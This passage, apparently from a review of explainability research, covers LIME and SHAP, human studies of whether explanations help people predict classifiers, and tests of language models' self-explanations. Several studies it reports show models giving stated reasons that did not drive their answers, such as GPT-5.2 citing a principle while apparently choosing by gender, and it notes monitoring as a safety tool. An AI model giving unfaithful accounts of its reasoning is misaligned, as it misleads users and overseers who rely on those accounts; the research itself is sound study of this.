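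Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and investigating the causes of misbehaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. The team already monitors models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

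In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, is more hopeful about understanding the parts. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of its neurons have one main function and only 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier studies had found most neurons in language models unreadable, and Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and newer models. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to still leaves the problem of working out what billions of parameters do together, and the proofs about four-number lists show how quickly small gaps add up.

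*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evidence from inside a network predicts its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks that several rules could solve. The rules gave the same answers on the training data but different answers out of distribution, so testing a network on familiar inputs couldn't show which rule it had learned. The researchers successfully predicted the rule from the network's attention patterns on familiar inputs.

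Removing those patterns, however, showed that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted. An internal pattern can therefore be a good predictor of a behaviour without producing it. The experiment had the advantage of a known set of possible rules, which nobody has for a large language model.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) predicts language models' errors on five tasks. In one, the model must say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier work had located the internal signals with which a model compares the price to each limit. To judge the model's answer to a new question, the researchers copy such a signal from that question into the model while it processes other questions that they know it answers correctly. If the signal leads to the same answer whichever question it is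 copied into, they predict that the answer is right. They call this counterfactual simulation, but it doesn't require anyone to predict the model's output for a changed input.

The researchers then made the questions less familiar, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the models less accurate. On familiar questions, methods based on these signals distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's own confidence did, or slightly better. On unfamiliar questions, they clearly outperformed earlier methods, and the best of them improved the average AUC by 13.84%. But the methods based on these signals require questions with known answers and a mechanism that someone has already found. The copying method also judges an answer only after the model has produced it, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't be used to identify in advance which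 questions to avoid.

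## Explanations of opaque classifiers, tested on people

Few people who rely on a classifier could reverse-engineer its weights. At best they get a post hoc explanation, a short account of one output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that her short employment history counted most against her, or a radiologist might see a coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most affected the result.

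An explanation makes an opaque classifier more predictable only if it identifies what determined the output and the person reading it understands it. The person then has to work out, from a few explained cases, a rule that also holds for cases without an explanation.

### How LIME explains one output

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the best-known explanation methods. LIME requires the ability to run a model but no access to its internals. It relies on the idea that a model too complicated to summarize as a whole may still behave simply near any one input.

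To explain how a black box classified a film review, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words deleted and runs the black box on each. It then fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and displays the coefficients of the few words that matter most. For a photograph, it greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Formally, LIME looks for the explanation

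ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, x is the input, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of words. L measures how badly g matches the black box near x:

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each z is an altered copy, and z′ lists which words it keeps. D is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls as D increases.

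Suppose a black box predicts a day's bike rentals from the temperature T as 600 − (T − 25)², a formula the user can't see. To explain its prediction of 500 rentals at 15 °C, we query it at that temperature and four others, set σ to 5, and fit a weighted line. The result is roughly 188 + 20T.

| Temperature | Black box | Weight in the fit | Fitted line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 °C | 200 | 0.02 | 288 |
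| 10 °C | 375 | 0.37 | 388 |
| 15 °C | 500 | 1.00 | 488 |
| 20 °C | 575 | 0.37 | 588 |
| 25 °C | 600 | 0.02 | 688 |
| 35 °C | 500 | not queried | 888 |

The explanation is that each extra degree adds 20 rentals. This works well near 15 °C. At 17 °C the user would expect 540 rentals, and the black box predicts 536. At 35 °C she would expect 400 more rentals than at 15 °C, but the black box predicts the same number. Above 25 °C, the black box predicts fewer rentals as the temperature rises. The explanation doesn't include the temperature range where it applies.

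Ribeiro and colleagues say that an explanation can be faithful near one input but not elsewhere. They suggest showing users several explanations, chosen to cover as many important features as possible. They also note that LIME's explanations can't express some kinds of behaviour. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, instead divides the difference between a baseline prediction and the actual output among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. Suppose a loan model's baseline risk is 10%. Adding only the applicant's debt makes it 16%, adding only her age makes it 12%, and adding both makes it 24%. Debt contributes 6 points if it comes first and 12 if it comes second,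 so its SHAP value is 9. Age's value is 5, and the two add up to the full 14-point difference. But a feature's SHAP value doesn't give the effect of changing that feature. Removing debt from the full prediction would lower the risk by 12 points, not 9.

### Measuring whether people predict better

A participant can predict a good model's output by working out the right answer herself. The film-review classifier that Hase and Bansal used was right 81% of the time, so someone who judged every review correctly would match its output on 81% of reviews without knowing anything about it. They chose test items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces that person's score to 50%.

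An explanation can also reveal the output people are asked to predict. LIME displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees LIME's output for a test item can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining one set of examples and testing people on others. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input and asked people to predict the output for an edited version, which had an even chance of being different. Participants had to answer every item, so a method could not score well by covering only the easy ones.

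The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether one model would classify a film review as positive and whether another would use a table of census facts to classify a person's income as above $50,000. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions for the same new items. The change in their accuracy measured the benefit of the explanations.

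Besides LIME, the experiment included Anchor, which gives a rule under which the output almost always stays the same, and a prototype method, which shows the most similar example the model has learned. It also included a decision-boundary method, which shows a series of edits that would flip the output, and a composite of all four. This table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. The columns for text and tables each combine both kinds of test, and the other two columns each combine both kinds of data.

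| | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant (p = 0.014 for LIME on tables and p = 0.032 for prototypes in the counterfactual test). With twenty comparisons, we would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no method helped. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of 5 points.

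Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who gave an explanation a higher rating were more likely to predict the model's output correctly.

In one of their failures, the model gave a positive label to a review that began "A bittersweet film" and praised it as "rich with human events". Changing "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid" flipped the output to negative. LIME had listed the three original words, but with weights under 0.04 against a starting score of 0.91, so a reader had no reason to expect a flip. Anchor's rule was that the output stays positive while "bittersweet" is present, so it did not apply once that word was replaced. After seeing explanations, participants got 7 of 13 answers right.

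LIME may have helped more with tables than with text because a table has the same columns in every row, so what someone learns from one explanation is more likely to apply to the next case. For text, LIME's coefficients describe the effect of deleting a word, and the new words in an edited review have no coefficients.

### Highlighted regions in photographs

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that Hase and Bansal's participants always saw the examples without explanations first, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They instead gave each method to a different group of people. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested heatmaps, which highlight the regions of an image that most affected the output.

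Participants saw five photographs with the model's output and a heatmap, then predicted the output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times. One control group never saw heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, computed without the model, in case any extra picture made people pay more attention.

Each participant had one of three tasks, each with a different classifier. The first classifier separated huskies from wolves using the background. The second identified two plant families from leaves that laypeople could not tell apart by shape. The third, a standard network, often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the model's outputs were wrong. The table gives accuracy in the final round for three of the six heatmap methods.

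| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No heatmap | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Saliency | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |

Over all three rounds, three of the six methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and three with leaves. Only SmoothGrad helped with both. No method helped with the foxes.

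Unfaithful heatmaps don't seem to explain the failure, at least by a common test of faithfulness that removes the highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score drops. Heatmaps that did well on this test were not more useful to people, and some of the methods that did best on it were among the least useful.

Colin and colleagues think the problem is that a heatmap shows where the decisive region is but not what about it matters. Most people can guess the rule if the highlighted region is snow, but if it is a fox's ear, the model may be using the ear's shape, size or colour. Heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation, although three tasks are few to generalize from. The explanation also fits Popowski and colleagues' experiment on social media feeds, where people did well only if the algorithm tracked something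 that readily came to mind.

### Noticing an irrelevant cue

Someone who knows that a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow can predict its errors as well as its outputs, such as mistaking a husky in snow for a wolf. Ordinary accuracy tests often miss this kind of fault. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same irrelevant cues as the training data. One well-known classifier recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph.

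The husky task comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its outputs, including two errors, on a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. When asked how the classifier worked, 12 students mentioned the snow. After seeing LIME's explanations of the same ten outputs, 25 mentioned it, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and the researchers had built the classifier with one glaring fault.

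"Why Should I Trust You?" tested explanations on laypeople, using two classifiers that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist. One relied on accidents of the data, such as the word "Posting" in message headers, and scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while a cleaned-up version scored 88.6%. On religious web pages from elsewhere, the first classifier scored 57.3% and the cleaned-up version 69.0%. People who saw explanations of a few outputs were good at choosing the classifier that did better on the web pages. In a follow-up, other laypeople improved the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore.

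In real use, nobody knows in advance which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants examined a dog breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. The researchers warned only some of them that the classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. This table gives the median ratings.

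| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and concept scores rejected the flawed model. Concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept the user specifies, so they can't reveal a cue that nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning. But people who saw heatmaps or concept scores without a warning gave the flawed model a median of 3 and the sound model a median of 4. They seem to have had some doubts about the flawed model, but not enough to reject it.

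The researchers also used a computer to compare explanations of models they had trained to rely on a hospital tag in X-rays, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when a model ignored it. They did not reliably reveal the blur. A user who inspects only X-rays without the tag cannot see it highlighted.

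*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. Its evidence is a computed score, which can help assess whether explanations contain the necessary information but not whether people would notice that information. A heatmap's user needs enough subject knowledge to realize that a highlighted region is irrelevant, just as the researchers needed it to spot the asthma rule.

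### Written accounts of SHAP values

SHAP values usually appear in charts, which many people find hard to read. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires of explanations, some experts found the charts confusing and suggested plain text instead, which language models can now write.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn SHAP values into short narratives. In the study, 68 laypeople answered questions about a credit model's decisions, with a chart for some cases and a narrative for others. With a narrative, 83.8% chose the correct summary of why the applicant had received the assessment, compared with 33.8% with a chart. When asked how changing two features would probably affect the decision, a simple form of counterfactual simulation, 64.7% were right with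 a narrative and 48.5% with a chart (p = 0.029).

The second result is encouraging, but every participant had an explanation to consult while answering. The experiment therefore shows that narratives are easier to use than charts, not that readers learned to predict the model on cases without an explanation, which is what Hase and Bansal's forward test measured.

A narrative can also introduce errors. One published example says that an applicant lives in "their own house", although he rents according to the data, and describes savings of under 100 marks as significant. In a separate survey, laypeople found the narratives convincing 93.2% of the time. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports that written context raised laypeople's average rating for understandability from 1.55 to 3.28. Given what Hase and Bansal found about ratings, neither figure is good evidence that people could predict the model's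 behavior.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 participants judged whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and, for most groups, also wrote a narrative defending it, without using SHAP. The narratives did not make people significantly more accurate than the prediction alone (p = 0.44), but they did affect how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), with neutral narratives producing the clearest increase. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong, whereas users who could reason about its errors would follow it less in those cases.

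Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested SHAP-based narratives on language models, not people. The models judged forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. When asked how large each forecast's error was, they chose the right size range 39% of the time with a narrative and 42% without. They did slightly better with narratives at predicting how the forecast would respond to changed inputs (58% against 53%), but this difference was not significant.

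The researchers then gave the forecasting model misleading figures for past consumption, such as unusually low use in winter. The evaluators recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one. The narratives described the SHAP values as if the inputs made sense. People might not react the same way, but Marusich and colleagues observed extra reliance in people, which is a reason to check.

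### Poor explanations or poor tests

Weak results may mean that the explanations are poor, or that the tests can't detect their benefits. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned by the time they made predictions. Later studies made remembering easier. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) alternates between learning and testing, and Colin and colleagues let participants look back at earlier examples. But fifteen or sixteen examples may still be too few to learn how a neural network behaves, and someone who uses a model every day sees far more.

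Balancing the test items also makes prediction harder. The film-review model was wrong on about a fifth of ordinary reviews but on half of the test items. Balancing is a sensible way to separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of films, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how well people would predict the model in everyday use, where they could usually do so by judging the review themselves.

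A test can also be too easy if participants do well without using the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found this with language models in place of people. On several datasets, the models predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs from the task description and class names alone, even though half of those outputs were wrong. Explanations helped most clearly when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. An easy test can't fully explain Hase and Bansal's results, because their participants started at between 63% and 71% and had plenty of room to improve.

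Colin and colleagues' results are the best evidence that the explanations themselves are sometimes the problem. Their procedure can detect when an explanation is useful, since it found a gain of 21 percentage points when a heatmap highlighted the background behind a wolf. No heatmap helped with the foxes, even though people had more room to improve there. Hase and Bansal's results are harder to interpret because, given their margins of error, most of the methods could have helped modestly.

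Explanations might also help with tasks that these experiments did not test. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, uses a task like Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of counterfactual simulation, in which participants themselves look for a change to the input that would alter the output.

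## Language models' explanations of their own answers

LIME and SHAP explain a classifier by running it on many altered inputs. A language model can also explain its own answers in ordinary sentences. For example, a user who asks whether a patient has heart disease can ask for the reasons too. These self-explanations need no extra software, and they can express things that a list of coefficients can't, such as that a symptom matters only in older patients. But the model generates them like any other text, and nothing ensures that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined its answer.

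Counterfactual simulation can check whether a model's explanation helps people predict its answers to changed inputs. Suppose a model concludes that a man in his forties doesn't have heart disease and gives his age as the main reason. Someone who believes this explanation will be less sure that the model would give the same answer for a man over 60 with identical test results. If her expectations are repeatedly wrong, the stated reasons are a poor guide to how the model behaves.

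### Precision and plausibility

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) formalized this test for language models. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer a changed question x′. They write her inference as h(x′), and set h(x′) = ⊥ if the explanation gives her no way to tell. An explanation has high generality if it lets her infer the model's answers to many other questions, and high precision if those inferences match the model's actual answers.

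Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on questions that require combining several facts, and on judging which of two replies is better. The models' explanations had low precision, and precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. The researchers concluded that training a model to win people's approval may not make its explanations more accurate. Hase and Bansal had similarly found that people's ratings of explanations of classifiers did not predict how well they could anticipate the classifiers' output.

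One weakness of precision as a measure is that a reader can often predict a model's answer without any explanation. Changed questions may also require knowledge that the explanation doesn't contain. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The changed question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the reader has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

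### Normalised simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, deal with the first problem by measuring the simulatability gain. Each predictor answers twice. Both times it sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, but it sees the explanation only once. The researchers then divide the gain by the largest one that was possible:

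NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the increase in prediction accuracy that explanations bring, divided by the largest increase possible. If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85, the NSG is 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the mistakes. The same increase from 0.50 would give an NSG of only 0.10. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse. The score is unstable when accuracy without explanations is close to 1, because a handful of questions can then change it greatly.

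The study covers 18 models from five families, including some of the strongest available at the time. Each model answered yes-or-no questions based on records from six datasets, such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. A seventh dataset consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset.

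For the changed question, they looked for another record in the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Earlier methods had edited records by program, which can produce impossible people. One such edit moved a breast cancer patient's age into her thirties but still described her as having reached menopause at 40 or later. Using existing records avoids this. (The employee records are themselves synthetic, and a program generated the dilemmas, so real people stand behind only five of the seven datasets.)

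Five language models made the predictions in place of human readers. The table shows their average accuracy for seven of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
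| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Explanations improved predictions for every model, by 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The very small models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, scores showed no clear trend as size increased. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored highest. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference.

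NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where several models' explanations made predictions less accurate overall. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%. A smaller experiment with questions about social stereotypes also produced low scores, 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. NSG also fell as the researchers allowed the two records to differ in more features, so these explanations, like LIME's, work best for cases close to the one they describe.

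Some predictions fail because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation by asking two models the same questions many times. A predictor who knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, more than twice the 35.6% achieved with the model's explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the maximum was 91.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore has a cause other than variation between runs.

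### Explanations borrowed from other models

A predictor might benefit from any sensible discussion of the case, whoever wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table averages results for the three largest or strongest models in each family, or both models where the study included only two.

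| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Predictors did better with a model's own explanation than with another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and none of these differences is plausibly due to chance. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. The changed question described someone with more education and a longer tenure, and the two models answered it differently. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's.

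Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Part of the advantage could come from written reasoning that is available to the model but not to an outsider, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write any reasoning, also had an advantage.

Explanations borrowed from another model achieved between 88% and 95% of the score of the model's own, as the table also shows, so most of the benefit is not specific to the model. A borrowed explanation may be accurate if both models weigh the evidence in the same way, but it can't be a report of what happened inside a model that didn't write it. Mayne and colleagues call NSG a measure of faithfulness, but it seems closer to a measure of usefulness to the reader, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats as a separate quality.

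In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked in another way for privileged knowledge that models might have of their own behaviour, and found none. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of how one of the two behaves, then asked both to predict that model's behaviour in new cases. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers aren't sure why other studies disagree, but suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may take more training data to appear when the cases are as varied as theirs.

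### When the stated reason is wrong

In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the four women. This time GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, although anyone who had read its explanation would have expected it to continue again.

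Both answers kill the men, so they fit a choice based on the pedestrians' gender better than one based on the stated principle. GPT-5.2 answered each version only once, so this could be a coincidence, though Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of pairs for the smallest model and 6% to 9% for the larger ones. These figures probably overstate how often explanations mislead, because they include pairs that the predictors would have got wrong anyway and pairs on which the model's own answers are erratic.

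The researchers also checked whether the explanations hid prejudice. In the income questions, these failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. In the breast cancer questions, the failures were 1.83 times as common when one patient had received radiation therapy and the other had not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble putting complicated considerations into words. In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation of an income prediction, but its answer changed when those details did.

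Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Karvonen and colleagues describe a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who accepted the stated reason would have expected the model to pick the show just as often after the move.

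### When people make the predictions

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested people in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. They used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and changed each one in seven ways. Three language models wrote some of the new questions, and the researchers made the rest through more controlled edits, such as replacing "all" with "some" or adding a relevant fact.

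The 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to the changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is an NSG of about 5%. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

The evidence is thin for Hong and Roth's claim that explanations consistently improved people's accuracy. Accuracy rose for five of the seven kinds of question, stayed the same for one and fell for one. The largest gain was six points on 100 questions. With about 700 questions in all, a gain of two points could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, which improved too little to justify it.

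The volunteers' comments suggest when explanations help. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible American pupils free or cheaper lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out the model's answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch at school. In other cases, the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss, so volunteers had to guess. Explanations could also lead people to abandon a correct prediction. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

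Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. The weaker of two model judges improved by about 31 percentage points on average, and the stronger by about 15. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the model judges also saw explanations from two other models and could decline to guess, so they may have gained partly by guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, a model judge made the same prediction as the volunteers only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for unrelated guesses on a yes-or-no question.

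### Reasons given before and after the answer

A model can write its reasoning before it answers or justify its answer afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared both with explanations that point to a part of the input, as LIME does. Three models answered a question about a passage from Wikipedia. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows by how many percentage points each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

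| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reasons given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, and reasons given after the answer helped little. Quoting the influential sentence worked better than rewording the evidence in smoother prose, which further suggests that readable explanations aren't necessarily useful.

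Much of the benefit again came from information about the task. When GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models' answers, reading Llama's reasoning improved its score by 18.2 points on average, compared with 20.3 points from reading those models' own reasoning. Some of the reasoning may also have revealed the answer. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The reasoning had already noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. Knowing this about the passage is useful for that question but reveals little about how the model would treat other passages.

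The ranking differs in other studies. In Hong and Roth's earlier experiment, reasons given after the answer were slightly more useful to the model judges than step-by-step reasoning. For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations written for the user were more useful than the reasoning traces. The explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. Step-by-step reasoning may have done so well on the Wikipedia questions because it often repeats the relevant parts of a passage, which may also help in answering a second question about that passage.

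### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Researchers use language models as predictors because testing 7,000 pairs on people would be slow and expensive. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* raises two objections to this. Its experiments use explanations of small text classifiers, and its simulated users are language models with at most 15 billion parameters, but the objections could also apply to self-explanations.

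Simulated users do the classifier's task themselves and largely ignore the explanations. On several datasets, they predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs knowing only the task and the class names. Since half of those outputs were wrong, the simulated users must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, apparently because different models tend to err on the same cases. Three simulated users built by different companies agreed with each other on about 85% of their predictions.

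Explanations changed simulated users' predictions very little, even when the explanations varied in quality. For a classifier that sorted biographies by profession, one explanation method associated dentists with words like "teeth" and "dentistry", while another offered "professor" and "faculty", which counted against the dentist class. Simulated users scored 71.2% with either method. Telling them explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

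If the class names are replaced with Class_0 and Class_1, a simulated user can't solve the task directly and has to learn from the examples and explanations. But hiding the names also rewards any explanation that reveals them. To demonstrate this, the researchers invented an explanation that consists only of the class's real name, such as "surgeon" beside a biography labelled Class_0. It contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it outscored every real method that explained the classifier through concepts. Removing the exact names from explanations wouldn't be enough, because a synonym would also reveal them.

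Mayne and colleagues subtract a no-explanation baseline, which partly answers the first objection. If a predictor can get 70% right by diagnosing the patients itself, it can do so with or without the explanations, so the 70% cancels out. The baseline also has to include the model's first answer. When the researchers left that out, the apparent benefit of explanations was largest for Qwen 3 0.6B, the model with the least informative explanations. Qwen 3 0.6B gives nearly the same answer to every question in a dataset, so a predictor can learn a lot from seeing one answer.

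But an explanation can also improve a prediction by helping the predictor with the task, for example by drawing its attention to a relevant symptom. The gain measured by subtraction includes this improvement, although the predictor has learned nothing specific to the model. The test with borrowed explanations is a better check, and it leaves an advantage of only 1.7 to 4.3 points. Subtraction doesn't remove the effect of leaked answers either, because they appear only in the round with explanations. Mayne and colleagues avoided that kind of leak because they didn't hide the class names. If predictors ignore useful information in the explanations, the measured gain will be too small.

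The gain from explanations also depends on how readily the predictor expects a change. When the model's answer stayed the same across a pair, Qwen 3 32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. A predictor that always repeated the first answer would never make this mistake, so part of the gain may come from making predictors less likely to predict a change. Gemini 3 Flash made the mistake 17.2% of the time without explanations, and its accuracy rose by 4.8 points with them, compared with 11.9 for Qwen 3 32B. These gains are 23% and 34% of the possible improvement, respectively.

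Mayne and colleagues' five predictors broadly agreed on which models had the most useful explanations, so the study is better evidence of how models compare than of how much a particular reader would gain from their explanations. For human readers, the best available estimate is still the two-point gain among Hong and Roth's 28 volunteers.

### Explaining mistakes

Most of these tests use ordinary questions and answers. Karvonen and colleagues instead collected surprising behaviour, including many errors, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt. Another language model then picked out something unexpected in them and edited the prompt to find the cause.

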